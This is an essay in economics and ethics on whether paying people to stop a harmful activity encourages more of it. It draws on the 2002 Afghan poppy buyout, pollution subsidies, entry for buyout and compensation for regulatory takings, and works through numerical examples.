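# Whether paying off those who cause harm encourages more of it: the moral hazard objection to buyouts

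## The objection and its premises

A buyout is a payment to people who profit from a harmful activity, in return for stopping it. The moral hazard objection is that such a payment leads to more of the harm the payer wants to end, because other people see that they can earn a reward by causing harm or threatening to. The objection comes up in debates over subjects as different as opium farming and the development of advanced AI.

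In the spring of 2002 the British government, which led the Western allies' work on Afghan drugs, offered Afghan farmers money to give up their opium poppies. SIGAR's *Counternarcotics* (2018), a review by the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, reports a one-time payment of $350 for each jerib (a fifth of a hectare) of poppy destroyed. The offer had obvious appeal because most of the heroin used in Britain came from Afghanistan, the farmers were poor, and the new Afghan state had almost no police to enforce a ban. In November Clare Short, the British minister for international development, told Parliament that the scheme had destroyed an estimated 20 to 30 per cent of the crop, according to Hansard (2002), the official record of debates.

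Farmers, however, had adapted to the offer. Officials in Nangarhar province said that summer that some farmers had claimed far larger fields than government surveys showed, according to a Washington Post dispatch carried by Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. A British official described videotapes of farmers frantically slitting poppy bulbs for their sap before workers crushed the plants. According to a later Washington Post account, which the Cato Institute quotes, word of the money set off a "poppy-growing frenzy", with farmers planting as much as they could so that they could offer part of the crop to the British and sell the rest. Felbab-Brown (2016), in *Counterinsurgency, Counternarcotics, and Illicit Economies in Afghanistan*, lists corruption and moral hazard among the scheme's problems. Britain had committed $71.75 million to the scheme and dropped it in less than a year.

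It is much less clear how much extra opium the offer caused. Cultivation was already rebounding from a Taliban ban, which had cut it from 82,000 hectares to 8,000 in a single year, according to the figures SIGAR cites. The ban had left many farmers with debts they could repay only by growing opium again. The plants that workers began cutting in April 2002 were already in the ground, so any large-scale extra planting must have come the next season, when farmers had these other reasons to plant.

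### Moral hazard in insurance and outside it

The term "moral hazard" comes from the insurance trade. Kenneth Arrow began the modern economic analysis of it with *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). He noted that insurers would like the insured event to be outside the policyholder's control, but that it never entirely is. A house fire may be largely bad luck, but carelessness makes one more likely, and in extreme cases the policyholder might commit arson. A medical bill depends on the illness, but also on the patient's choice of doctor and willingness to use medical services.

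Mark Pauly answered Arrow in a short 1968 comment, *The economics of moral hazard* (reprinted 2010). A patient with full cover demands care as though it were free, even though the premium has to rise to pay for it. Everyone who buys the policy shares the cost of one patient's extra visits, so no single patient has a reason to hold back. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a retrospective from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, quotes Pauly's view that this behaviour is "a result not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior".

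The phrase has since spread beyond insurance. In the looser sense that the objection to buyouts needs, moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or cause more harm, when someone else will bear the cost. An insurer has some hold over policyholders, who have signed a contract, paid a premium, and often keep part of the loss through a deductible. A government offering a buyout has no such hold over future claimants, the people who might start or expand a harmful activity because they expect to be paid to stop. They have signed nothing, and the government may not know who they are.

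Buyouts also differ from insurance in who bears the loss beforehand. An uninsured householder who is careless with fire loses the house, and insurance moves that loss to someone else. A poppy farmer never bore the harm of heroin addiction in Britain. A buyout doesn't change that, but it gives the farmer a second way to earn from the crop. For the largest harms, nobody can make the person responsible bear the loss even afterwards. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, argues that no award of damages could make a defendant bear the loss from a laboratory accident that killed millions.

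As with insurance, evidence is needed to show how strongly people respond to an incentive, and the same incentive can change one kind of behaviour without changing another. Braynen (2013), in *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards*, cites a large experiment by the research organisation RAND, which found that people did not take better care of themselves when they paid more of their own medical costs. Rates of smoking and obesity stayed the same. Arrow, however, reported as a common observation that wide insurance cover increases the demand for medical care.

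### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the case against paying runs as follows:

1. Other people will expect the payment, or will learn of it.
2. This raises the return they can expect from causing harm, or from threatening to.
3. Some of them will act on it, and cause harm that they would not otherwise have caused.
4. The harm they add outweighs the good of ending the present harm.
5. Therefore the payer should not pay.

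The first premise is false if the payment stays secret. Secrecy is hardly possible when the payer makes the offer to thousands of farmers, but it may be possible when the payer deals with a single firm.

The second premise is false if future claimants have no prospect of being paid. Parliament compensated British slave owners when it abolished slavery, and nobody could then acquire slaves in Britain's colonies in the hope of another payment. The premise is also weaker if the payer is unreliable. In one Nangarhar village that a Washington Post reporter visited, none of the promised money had arrived three months after workers cut down the poppies, and the farmers were threatening to replant. Anyone who saw this would have learned to trust the next offer less.

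Raising the return to harm produces more of it only if the increase changes people's decisions. Suppose a newcomer sees a one in ten chance of a buyout that would leave him $5,000 better off than carrying on. That chance is worth $500 to him. It will draw him into the trade if he would otherwise have expected to lose $300 by entering, but not if he would have expected to lose $3,000. The third premise therefore depends on how many people are close to the margin. It is false if there are none, or if those who are close have scruples or do not respond.

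The objection also depends on the baseline, which is what each person would have done if no payment had been possible. Reporters described three reactions in Afghanistan that differ by this measure. A farmer who exaggerates the size of his field cheats the payer but does not grow any extra opium. A farmer who drains the bulbs before the workers arrive sells opium that he would have sold anyway, so the payer has bought less than it thinks. Only the farmer who plants extra poppies because of the offer adds to the harm, and his reaction is the hardest to distinguish from the rebound already under way.

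Most serious disagreement is likely to be about the fourth premise, since it requires comparing a harm that people can observe now with one they have to forecast. Economists faced a similar comparison when they studied insurance. Arrow thought the welfare case for insurance "overwhelming" and did not believe that moral hazard altered the case for much more of it. Pauly concluded that some medical expenses should go uninsured, and Arrow conceded in reply that complete cover is not the best arrangement when insurance changes what people demand. Neither treated moral hazard as settling the matter by itself. Likewise, the first three premises establish a drawback to buyouts, but whether it is decisive depends on how bad the present harm is and how long it would otherwise last.

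The final step also has a gap, because it assumes a choice between this payment and no payment, when the payer may be able to offer different terms.

### Before the payment and after it

A buyout can change other people's behaviour before or after the payment. The anticipation effect comes before any payment, because people expect one, as when a farmer plants extra poppies on hearing that the British will pay. The precedent effect comes afterwards, because of what people learn from the payment. For example, a farmer in the next province might see his neighbours collect their money and take up poppies himself the following year.

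The distinction matters because either effect can be strong when the other is weak or absent. A payment that nobody expected has no anticipation effect, yet it may set a strong precedent. A scheme that officials discuss for years and then close for good may cause a rush beforehand and little afterwards. By the time a payer has to decide, any actions people took in anticipation have already happened, so refusing can only affect what people expect next time.

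This is why a policy of never paying is hard to keep. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to follow when the moment comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard example of a flood plain where it would be best for society if nobody built houses, but where houses, once built, are worth protecting with costly flood defenses. People would not live there if they knew that the government would never build dams and levees. But they know that the government will protect them if enough of them build. So, unless a law forbids it, they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

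The problem arises because nothing makes future officials consider how their choices, once people foresee them, affect what people do today. It can arise even when nobody is foolish or wicked, and Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause. People need only some ability to predict the policy, not perfect foresight. The first premise of the argument against buyouts is therefore easier to satisfy than it may look, because future claimants don't need a promise if they have a fair idea of how the payer will behave under pressure.

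The reasoning has a simple mathematical form. In the two-period version, social welfare *S* depends on what people do in each period, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and on the government's policy in each, *π*₁ and *π*₂. Officials who wait until the second period treat *x*₁ as settled and choose the best *π*₂ from there. Officials who could commit themselves in advance would take one more term into account:

(∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)]

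The first factor, the anticipation effect, is how much people's behaviour now responds to the policy they expect later. The bracket measures how much that behaviour affects welfare, both directly and through what people do in the second period. If either is zero, deciding case by case loses no welfare. For a buyout, the first factor corresponds to the third premise, and the bracket gives the value of the added harm considered in the fourth.

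The committee that awarded the two economists the Nobel Prize (2004) called this time consistency problem the key insight of their article. Jakarta is a modern version of the flood plain, where the government has proposed a sea wall against frequent and worsening floods. Hsiao (2023), in *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta*, models developers and residents who take flood risk into account, and finds that moral hazard from government protection keeps people on the coast even over the long run. Incentives to move inland reduce the problem. These results come from a model, but they suggest that the effect can be large as well as logically possible.

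The remedy in this literature is a rule that binds officials in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the bluntest version for floods, "no flood relief, period", but notes that a rule can also set different responses for different circumstances. A government worried about moral hazard could therefore adopt a rule other than "never pay".

Time inconsistency can also tempt a payer to break a promise. Kydland and Prescott's second example is the patent. Once an invention exists, society does best in the short run if the government withholds the protection that encouraged the work, but a government that did this would soon see fewer inventions. A government that has promised to pay farmers for destroying their crops faces a similar temptation once the crops are gone.

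### Objections that do not depend on incentives

People who dislike a buyout often have other reasons that evidence about incentives does not address. They may believe that wrongdoers do not deserve to be paid, that paying people who do harm makes the payer complicit, or that it is unfair to make taxpayers cover a cost that others created.

Braynen disputes fellow philosopher Benjamin Hale's view that moral hazard is morally neutral. If people are by default responsible for the costs of their own actions, then shifting those costs to someone else needs a justification. Braynen allows that there may be a good one. For example, if poor parents let their children play school sports only when the family has medical insurance, and every child is entitled to play, then justice may require accepting the extra risk. A buyout can be defended against a taxpayer's complaint in the same way.

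The incentive objection can fail while the objection about desert still stands. Suppose that only the payer and the recipient ever learn of a payment, and that the recipient stops for good. No future claimant can respond to the payment, so the first premise is false and the incentive objection no longer applies. But secrecy does not make the recipient more deserving or the payer less complicit, and taxpayers still bear the cost. The recipient must stop for good in this example because he knows about the payment and might otherwise start again to collect a second one.

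The incentive objection can also apply where the objection about desert is weak. Malik Ziauddin, a 65-year-old farmer in Nangarhar, told the Washington Post's reporter that his village would not grow poppies if it had water. It is hard to feel strongly that he deserves nothing for giving up his crop, yet a public payment to him could draw in new growers just as surely as a payment to a rich trafficker. If a private donor paid instead, the complaint on behalf of taxpayers would no longer apply, but the incentive would be just as strong. Someone who would still oppose the payment if it were secret, permanent and privately funded is objecting on grounds of desert or complicity, and findings about how future claimants behave should not be expected to change that person's mind.

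## How paying people to stop can draw in more of them

Much of the theory of how people respond to such payments comes from an argument about pollution. Economists asked whether paying a factory to emit less has the same result as charging it for its emissions. Nobody expects a charge to attract more polluting factories. If a payment had the same effect as a charge, the case against buyouts would be wrong in its third premise, that a payment leads some people to cause harm they would not otherwise have caused.

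### Coase's cattle

The argument that paying people to stop has the same effect as charging them for the harm goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy the crop, which sells at $1 a ton. Two steers destroy three tons a year and three destroy six, so the third steer costs the farmer $3. If the cattle-raiser is legally liable, he must pay $3 more to keep that steer. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, which he gives up by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it brings in at least $3 more than his other costs. The herd is the same size under both laws, and only the amount of money each man ends up with differs.

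Economists call the general result the Coase theorem, and it depends on strict conditions. In Medema's (2020) version, resources go to their most efficient uses whoever holds the rights at the start, provided that people are rational and bargaining costs nothing. The stronger claim, that the outcome is identical under either law, needs further assumptions, including that people's wealth does not limit what they can offer for the things they value.

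Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. A farmer can do all this with one neighbour, but not with people who might buy cattle next year, because he does not know who they are. Oates and Baumol (1975), in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, thought private bargains plausible only where there are few people on both sides, which rules out most air and water pollution.

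### Expanding before the deal

Even with two neighbours, the size of the payment depends on what the farmer expects to happen without it. If he expects his neighbour to keep three steers, he will pay up to $6 a year to be rid of them all. If he expects four, which would destroy ten tons of his crop, he will pay up to $9, which is what it would cost him to fence his land instead. The cattle-raiser therefore has a reason to buy a fourth steer, or to convince the farmer that he is about to.

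Coase saw this and granted that it might be profitable. He set it aside, arguing that such manoeuvres are "preliminaries to an agreement" and don't affect the size of the herd in the long run. This is true in his example, where the two men make one bargain and keep it. But the fourth steer destroys four more tons of crop each year until they agree. That loss is minor if the men agree within weeks but serious if negotiations take years or the damage is permanent.

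Inflating the baseline also costs money. Suppose a payer offers $3 for each steer given up, counting from last year's herd. An owner of three steers will buy a fourth if it would lose him $1 over the year, because the payment exceeds the loss, but not if it would lose him $5. Lying is often cheaper, and some farmers in Nangarhar lied about the size of their fields.

It is not obvious which way people will lie. *Optimal Control of Upstream Pollution under Asymmetric Information* (Kerschbamer and Maderner, 2001) models a country that pays its upstream neighbour to pollute less without knowing how much the neighbour cares about the environment. In the model, the payments lead the neighbour to exaggerate its concern, even though playing it down might seem a better way to make continued pollution look likely.

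### Newcomers and the industry's total

Coase's example has one cattle-raiser and no possibility of a second. In the 1960s, economists who replied to the claim of equivalence examined what happens when others can start raising cattle nearby.

Paying a firm to cut its emissions gives it the same reason to cut back as charging it for them. Cropper and Oates (1992) illustrate this with sulphur in *Environmental Economics*, a survey of the field. Emitting another pound leaves a plant 10 cents worse off whether the government charges it 10 cents for each pound it emits or pays it 10 cents for each pound it avoids. But two papers of 1966, one by Kamien, Schwartz and Dolbear and the other by Bramhall and Mills, pointed to asymmetries between the two policies. The most important is that a charge lowers profits while a payment raises them, so over time firms leave an industry that faces a charge and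 join one that receives payments. Cropper and Oates explain that the number of firms will be right only if each firm bears the whole cost of its emissions. A firm that receives payments faces the right price for its last pound of sulphur but bears none of the cost of the rest.

In *Taxes versus subsidies*, a chapter of their textbook on environmental policy, William Baumol and Wallace Oates (1988) compare polluters who ask for public money to a hold-up man who wants his victims to pay for him to go straight. They allow that a firm may have a fair claim if it built its factories far from any town and the town later grew up around them. Their main result is that a subsidy tends to reduce each firm's emissions but is "apt to increase the emissions of the industry" above what they would be with no policy (quoted in Kohn, *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*). They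 gave a mathematical proof, credited to Eytan Sheshinski, but no numerical example.

Suppose that a factory making *y* units a year has costs of 100 + *y*² dollars. Its cost per unit is lowest at 10 units, where it is $20. Competition keeps the price at $20, so factories earn only a normal return. Customers buy 3,000 − 100*p* units at a price of *p* dollars, so at $20 they buy 1,000 units from 100 factories. Each unit made releases one unit of smoke.

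The government now offers every factory $3.60 for each unit by which its output falls below 10. Making a unit means giving up $3.60, so each factory cuts back to 8.8 units, and total smoke at first falls to 880. But the goods are now scarcer and their price has risen to $21.20, so each factory makes a profit of $13.44, including its payment. This attracts newcomers, who can claim the payment too. They keep arriving until the profit is gone, at which point 130 factories are making 8 units each. Total smoke is then 1,040, 4 per cent more than before the scheme began, and the government is paying out $936 a year.

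| | Factories | Output of each | Price | Total smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 100 | 10 | $20.00 | 1,000 |
| Payment of $3.60, before newcomers arrive | 100 | 8.8 | $21.20 | 880 |
| Payment of $3.60, after newcomers arrive | 130 | 8 | $19.60 | 1,040 |
| Charge of $3.60, after some factories leave | 64 | 10 | $23.60 | 640 |

The total has to rise in this example because the price has to end up below $20. At any price above $20, a factory could ignore the government's offer, make 10 units and profit, so more would open. At exactly $20, it could profit by accepting the offer. Only a lower price stops new factories from opening, and at a lower price customers buy more. Kohn credits the first part of this reasoning to the economist Stuart Mestelman.

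The example also assumes that smoke always rises in step with output and that newcomers do not drive up anyone's costs. When Mestelman simulated economies without these assumptions, the payment could reduce total emissions. In some cases, factories became cleaner per unit of output as they shrank. In others, newcomers had to compete for a limited supply of managers, whose rising pay kept the industry small. Kohn adds that factories could use the money to install cleaner equipment. Maxwell (1972), in *Note on charges and bribes in the long run within watersheds*, concluded that theory alone cannot determine whether either policy will raise or lower emissions within a single watershed in the long run.

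In an early reply, *A Note on the Symmetry between Bribes and Charges*, Plott and Mestelman (1968) modeled a government with incomplete information and found that the payment produced the best outcome while the charge did not. They concluded only that the ranking depends on the details of each model. The same caution applies to Baumol and Oates's result. They prove that paying polluters can increase pollution in industries where newcomers can enter cheaply and claim the same payment as everyone else, but they do not show how common such industries are.

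### Entering only to be bought

The newcomers in the pollution models still earn most of their income from customers. *Entry for Buyout* (Rasmusen, 1988) studies a firm that would lose money selling to customers and enters a market only because an established monopolist will buy it out.

*Entry*, a textbook chapter (Rasmusen 1999), gives a numerical example of a newcomer that enters a monopolist's market only because it can be bought out. The newcomer's best plan is to spend 300 on capacity. Competition would leave each firm with 299 in net revenue, so the newcomer would lose 1 and would stay out if nobody could buy it. If the monopolist buys the newcomer, he can charge a monopoly price again and earn 1,424 before subtracting the purchase price, which is 826 more than the two firms would earn in total as competitors. If they split this gain equally, the newcomer receives 299 + 413 = 712 for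 capacity that cost it 300.

The monopolist would like to deter newcomers by announcing that he will never buy one out. But once a newcomer has arrived, he keeps 712 if he pays and 299 if he refuses, so nobody would believe the announcement. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example shows the same time inconsistency. The monopolist's ability to start a price war also works against him, because the more it would damage the two firms, the more he will pay to avoid it. Likewise, someone who wants a government to buy him out does best to choose an activity that the government badly wants to end.

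The comparison is imperfect because Rasmusen's newcomer harms the monopolist but benefits customers, who gain 212.5 from the extra output while the industry's profits fall by 175. Entering to be bought out therefore makes society as a whole slightly better off in this example. When an activity harms the public, there may be no such gain to offset the cost.

Coase had described the same manoeuvre on a small scale. A farmer leaves a strip of land bare because its crop would be worth $10 but cost $11 to cultivate. Then a cattle-raiser who is liable for damage moves in next door, with a herd that would trample anything grown there. The farmer can now sow the strip, losing $1 a year and costing his neighbour $10 a year in compensation, in the hope that the neighbour will pay him to stop. Coase expected the two to reach an agreement quickly. Again, he did not consider whether others might start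 sowing too.

How likely a buyout has to be before it attracts newcomers is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a polluting plant costs $12 million to build and would earn $10 million over its life, so nobody builds it. Investors then come to believe that there is a chance *q* that the government will pay $15 million to close such a plant before it has earned anything. Building one is now worthwhile if

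15*q* + 10(1 − *q*) > 12, which means *q* > (12 − 10)/(15 − 10) = 0.4.

The top of the fraction is what the owner loses if no payment comes. The bottom is how much more he gets from being paid than from running the plant. Small changes in the numbers move the threshold a lot, as the following variations show.

| Cost of plant ($m) | Earnings without a buyout ($m) | Payment ($m) | Chance of payment needed |
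|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 15 | above 0.40 |
| 12 | 10 | 30 | above 0.10 |
| 12 | 10 | 12.5 | above 0.80 |
| 12 | 10 | 11 | no chance is high enough |
| 14 | 10 | 15 | above 0.80 |
| 16 | 10 | 15 | no chance is high enough |
| 12 | 11.5 | 15 | above 0.14 |

A payment smaller than the cost of the plant attracts nobody, even if it is certain. For example, nobody would build a $16 million plant to collect $15 million. So compensation at market value for a change in the law, here $10 million, would not make this plant worth building. The calculation changes if the owner would otherwise have risked closure with no compensation. A payer should worry most about activities that are already close to profitable, because even a one in six chance of a buyout can make them worth starting, as the last row of the table shows.

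A payer that lets plants operate while it decides also offers newcomers better terms, unless the wait is so long that investors heavily discount the payment. If the government pays the $15 million only after the plant has earned $4 million, the owner collects $19 million in all, and the threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.22.

If the payer's budget is limited, the number of newcomers is limited too. Suppose the government has money to close twenty plants and chooses them at random. Once fifty investors have built plants, each has a 0.4 chance of being chosen, and a fifty-first would expect to lose money. So up to fifty plants appear, the government closes twenty, and thirty keep running that nobody would have built without the scheme. Their owners regret building them, but the money is already spent, and running the plants earns more than leaving them idle.

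### Holding out for more

Payments can also prolong the harm that incumbents are already doing. Suppose that a firm expects $100 million in profits if it never closes, and the government offers it $110 million to close now. If the firm believes that the government will offer everyone $150 million in a year, it will do better to stay open, take another year's profits and accept then.

*Exit Incentives for Carbon Emissive Firms* (2025) analyses this problem mathematically. In the model, a regulator who wants firms to leave a polluting market must make them all the same offer, in proportion to their size, and the firms know how the offer will change over time. A single firm will leave for a payment equal to its expected future profits. When there are two firms, the regulator pays the second to leave its expected future profits, but must pay the first more than its own, because the first could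 wait for the later payment. More profitable firms stay longer. With figures from the crude oil market, the expected time until all production stops is longer when there are more firms, and considerably shorter when production is concentrated in a few of them.

Governments may hold out against each other in the same way. In the model's second version, two countries each pay their own producers to close. The country that closes its industry second benefits from the reduced damage after the first closure while still profiting from its own production, so each would prefer to wait. According to the paper, large oil producers are unlikely to agree on when to stop.

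Company takeovers suggest when people will stop waiting. Rasmusen presents a model by Grossman and Hart in which a bidder offers to buy a badly run company because he could make its shares worth more. Each small shareholder expects his share to be worth more than the offer if the bid succeeds, so he keeps it. If they all do this, the bid fails. But if there are only nine shareholders with one share each, and the bidder needs five, then five of them may accept a price just above the old one, because each knows that the bid will fail without him. A payer buying out a handful of firms could likewise pay nothing unless enough of them agree to stop. This would not work with thousands of farmers, since no single farmer's refusal would make any difference.

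Holding out harms the public directly, because the activity continues in the meantime. It can also attract newcomers by raising the buyout price. If incumbents push the payment for a plant in the earlier example from $15 million to $20 million, the minimum chance of payment needed to make building worthwhile falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

### When newcomers stay away

The simplest way to stop people from entering for the sake of a payment is to make newcomers ineligible for it. Cropper and Oates describe a scheme by Gene Mumy that does this while still giving existing firms an incentive to cut emissions. Each existing firm has a baseline, and it pays a charge on emissions above that baseline and receives a payment for reducing emissions below it. A newcomer has a baseline of zero, so it pays the charge on everything it emits. An existing firm keeps its right to payment even if it leaves the industry,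 and may sell that right.

Mumy's scheme, applied to the smoky factories at a rate of $3.60, has the same effect on smoke as a charge. Thirty-six of the hundred factories close for good and collect $36 a year each. The other sixty-four go on making 10 units of smoke each, so the total falls to 640. Nobody enters, because a newcomer would have to pay the charge, which would leave it no profit.

The charge on newcomers is essential. Suppose the government only sets a cut-off date, so that factories built later receive nothing but also pay nothing. All hundred old factories would close, because each would receive $36 a year for closing, more than it could earn by staying open. Their customers would still want the goods, so a hundred new factories would open to supply them. The government would pay $3,600 a year and total smoke would remain at 1,000. The new owners would be responding only to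 demand and would expect no payment, so this is not moral hazard, but it would still defeat the buyout. A payer who guards only against moral hazard could easily overlook it.

Greenmail, where a company's managers pay a hostile bidder to go away, has a similar effect. In a numerical example that Rasmusen adapts from Shleifer and Vishny, a second bidder values the company at 31 a share but must spend 8 to investigate it. If he has to compete with the first bidder, he will pay 27 and lose 4, so he stays out. Once the managers have paid off the first bidder, he can buy at 20 and gain 3. The payment draws him in by removing a rival, even though he does not expect to be paid off himself. The shareholders welcome him, but people who paid to end a harmful activity would not welcome whoever took it up next.

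Payments may also fail to attract newcomers when entry requires something scarce, such as a particular site. Cropper and Oates cite a proof by Martin Bailey that subsidies to polluters do not distort the use of resources when land prices fully reflect the subsidies. If the right to a payment comes with the land, anyone who buys the land to claim the payment pays for that right in the purchase price. The gain goes to whoever owned the site when the scheme became known, and the newcomer has no more reason to pollute than before.

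Having many potential newcomers can discourage all of them from entering. In Rasmusen's model, a monopolist gains little by buying out one newcomer if others will soon replace it, so he offers too little to make anyone want to be first. Entering to be bought out can also be less attractive when there are several established firms, presumably because each would rather that another paid. The argument about many newcomers assumes, though, that the payer foresees that others will follow the first, and that newcomers know this. British officials offered money for poppies in 2002 even though there were a very large number of potential growers.

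Every rule that treats newcomers differently requires the payer to tell old activity from new, which is easier with a power station than with a stock of chemicals. Raffensperger (2021), in *A price on warming with a supply chain directed market*, notes that paying people to destroy stocks of a chemical encourages them to secretly produce more of it. The credits once given for destroying refrigerant gases carried the same risk.

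## Compensating owners when the law turns against them

Paying owners market value gives nobody a reason to build a plant that would lose money, but it can encourage investment in plants that would be profitable if the law let them run. The government may ban such a plant after investors have lawfully built it. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes property outright, but courts have often let governments ban a use of property without paying. The economic argument against compensating these owners is that investors who expect compensation have no reason to consider the chance of a ban before they build.

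### Building under the threat of a ban

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that uncertainty about what the government will do is in many respects like any other uncertainty investors face. Nobody compensates a company when its product goes out of fashion, and the prospect of that loss makes companies careful about what they build. If the government covers losses from a change in the law, it removes the same reason for care.

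Suppose a plant costs $8 million to build and will earn $10 million over its life if the government allows it to run. There is a 30 per cent chance that the government will ban it as soon as it is finished. Without compensation, the plant is worth 0.7 × $10 million = $7 million to an investor, which is less than it costs, so nobody builds it. With full compensation, the investor receives $10 million whether or not the government bans the plant, so the investor builds it.

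Although the owner never receives more than the plant would have earned, society is $1 million worse off on average, because it has spent $8 million on a plant with an expected value of $7 million. The investor gains $2 million, while taxpayers can expect to pay 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million.

A smaller payment may not solve the problem. If the government only refunds the cost of construction, the plant is worth 7 + 0.3 × 8 = $9.4 million, and investors still build it. Any payment above about $3.3 million is enough to make building worthwhile. Market value isn't an independent limit either, because the price of a plant depends on what buyers expect the government to pay. If they expect it to pay the market price *v*, then *v* = 7 + 0.3*v*, which gives *v* = 10, so the price no longer includes a discount for the risk of a ban.

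Owners may reply that they relied on the law as it stood. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, calls this reasoning circular, because investors can reasonably expect compensation only if governments normally pay it. Investors' expectations therefore cannot settle whether compensating them is the better practice.

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, studied land that a government might acquire for a public project. If the government's decision does not depend on how owners have used their land, paying them nothing is efficient and paying them in full is not. For example, an owner who expects full compensation may build on the likely route of a highway, even though the road builders would have to demolish the building.

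Blume and colleagues found that neither rule is generally efficient if owners can influence the decision. Refusing to pay can even lead owners to destroy what the public wants the land for. In Kaplow's example, the government may want to protect a forest for an endangered species, and an owner who expects little or no compensation has a reason to cut the trees down first.

Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the basic result with a model in which the compensation rule does not affect how much landowners invest. However, the landowners in that model authorise how much land the government acquires, a power that the owners of a banned plant usually lack.

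Investors also need to consider a possible ban early because some decisions are hard to reverse. Masur and Nash argue in *Promoting Regulatory Prediction* that companies should anticipate stricter limits on greenhouse gases before they build more coal and gas plants. Emissions cannot be undone, and governments find it politically difficult to close existing plants.

### Rewarding foresight

Compensation can also change which kind of plant investors choose. Suppose a cleaner design costs $9 million, earns the same $10 million, and would be legal even after the ban. Without compensation, an investor can expect to make $1 million from the clean plant and lose $1 million on the dirty one. With full compensation, the dirty plant makes $2 million and the clean one still makes $1 million, so an investor who prepared for the ban does worse than one who ignored it.

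The legal scholar Saul Levmore discussed the rewards for foreseeing legal change in *Changes, Anticipations, and Reparations* (1999). Kaplow applies the same reasoning to gains. If a company invests in security research before the terrorist threat grows, and the government later subsidises only companies that start such research afterwards, other companies will learn not to prepare. Letting people keep the gains from foresight encourages it just as much as making them bear the losses from ignoring a risk.

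Moral hazard is a good reason not to compensate owners who knew that their activity was harmful and might become illegal. It is a much weaker reason when nobody could have known. Two investors with the same information may choose different designs because of taste or location. If the law later bans one design, refusing compensation rewards the investor who happened to choose the other.

### The case for paying

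The main argument for compensating owners is that refusing to pay also affects future investment. Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, called these effects demoralization costs. They include the distress of uncompensated owners and their sympathisers, and the production lost when these people, or others who fear the same treatment, work and invest less.

Michelman compared demoralization costs with settlement costs, which are the time, effort and resources needed to agree on compensation for the current claims and similar ones that would follow. The compensation itself does not count as a cost, because it only moves money from one person to another. A government should pay compensation if settlement costs are lower than demoralization costs. If each exceeds the net gain from the measure, the government should drop the measure.

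Suppose a ban brings a net gain of $50 million and would cause $20 million of demoralization if the owners received nothing. If it affects ten firms and settling with them costs $5 million, the government should pay. If it affects a million households and settling would cost $80 million, the government should impose the ban without paying.

The demoralization is hard to estimate. People continue to invest despite the risk of earthquakes, so it is not obvious why the risk of an uncompensated ban should discourage them more. Michelman's answer was that people can live with random accidents, but stay on edge and put effort into defending themselves if a majority might deliberately exploit them. He presented this as an assumption behind existing practice and did not claim to have shown that it was true. He also noted that people eagerly seek liquor licences even though government action may make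 their investment worthless.

Michelman's calculation leaves out the cost of plants that investors build because they expect compensation. In the earlier example, each such plant costs society $1 million. If this loss is included, the government should pay only when the demoralization costs exceed the settlement costs and the cost of overbuilding combined.

Fairness may favour payment even when demoralization is slight. Michelman imagined conservation officials who forbid travel across a wilderness, first by air and then by land, so that the owner of a small hunting camp has to close it. If few people hear about the case, it will discourage few investors, but he thought fairness still required compensation. Under his test, refusing to pay is fair if the owner could see that routinely refusing such claims would leave people like him at less risk in the long run than routinely paying them.

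Compensation also works as insurance. A private insurer could cover the plant in the example for a premium of about $3 million, but that would leave the investor with $7 million, so he still would not build. Government compensation gives him the same protection without the premium, which would have discouraged him from building. Kaplow adds that companies with many shareholders need little insurance, because each shareholder bears only a small part of any loss.

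A person whose savings are all in one small business cannot spread the risk, and private insurance may be unavailable or too expensive. Manufacturers sometimes know more than insurers about the hidden dangers of their products. Insurers then attract the worst risks and must raise prices, which drives safer customers away. People may also underestimate a risk, as many do with floods. Kaplow suggests that compulsory insurance may be better than free compensation in such cases, because the premium would still discourage risky investments. Blume and colleagues found that their conclusions hardly changed when they allowed for consumers who dislike risk.

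Finally, having to pay may restrain a government that would otherwise take property too freely. Kaplow points out that this argument is incomplete, because a government does not bear the costs of a ban but does not receive most of the benefits either. If it had to pay all the costs, it might do too little. Compensation might even lead governments to take more property, because owners who are paid have less reason to resist. Kaplow cites one study by Cordes and Weisbrod, which found that federal highway funding tended to shift towards states with lower compensation requirements. This suggests that having to pay makes governments do less, at least for roads.

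Whether that restraint is useful depends on what the government would otherwise ban or seize. People who expect it to seize dangerous goods will acquire fewer of them, which is desirable, but people who expect it to seize whatever is valuable will save and invest less. Compensation is therefore a more useful check on governments that single out opponents or unpopular minorities than on those that act against a well-established harm.

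### Harms that investors could foresee

Much depends on what the owner could have known when he invested. Michelman discusses a brickyard built far from any other activity. The city grew around it, and the authorities ordered the owner to stop making bricks, which cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000. The US Supreme Court upheld the order in 1915 without requiring compensation. Michelman thought this plainly wrong, because it was "fantastic" to say that the owner should have foreseen the conflict.

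Michelman took the opposite view where someone opens a brickworks beside existing houses. That owner has taken something from the neighbours without their consent, and closing the works only makes him give it back. Michelman also saw only a weak claim for someone who buys scenic land beside a highway while the public is debating whether to forbid building there. If the land is worth $100,000 with building allowed and $40,000 without, and each outcome is equally likely, a buyer would pay about $70,000. If the ban came and the government paid him the $60,000 difference, he would make $30,000 on a purchase that was meant to be a gamble.

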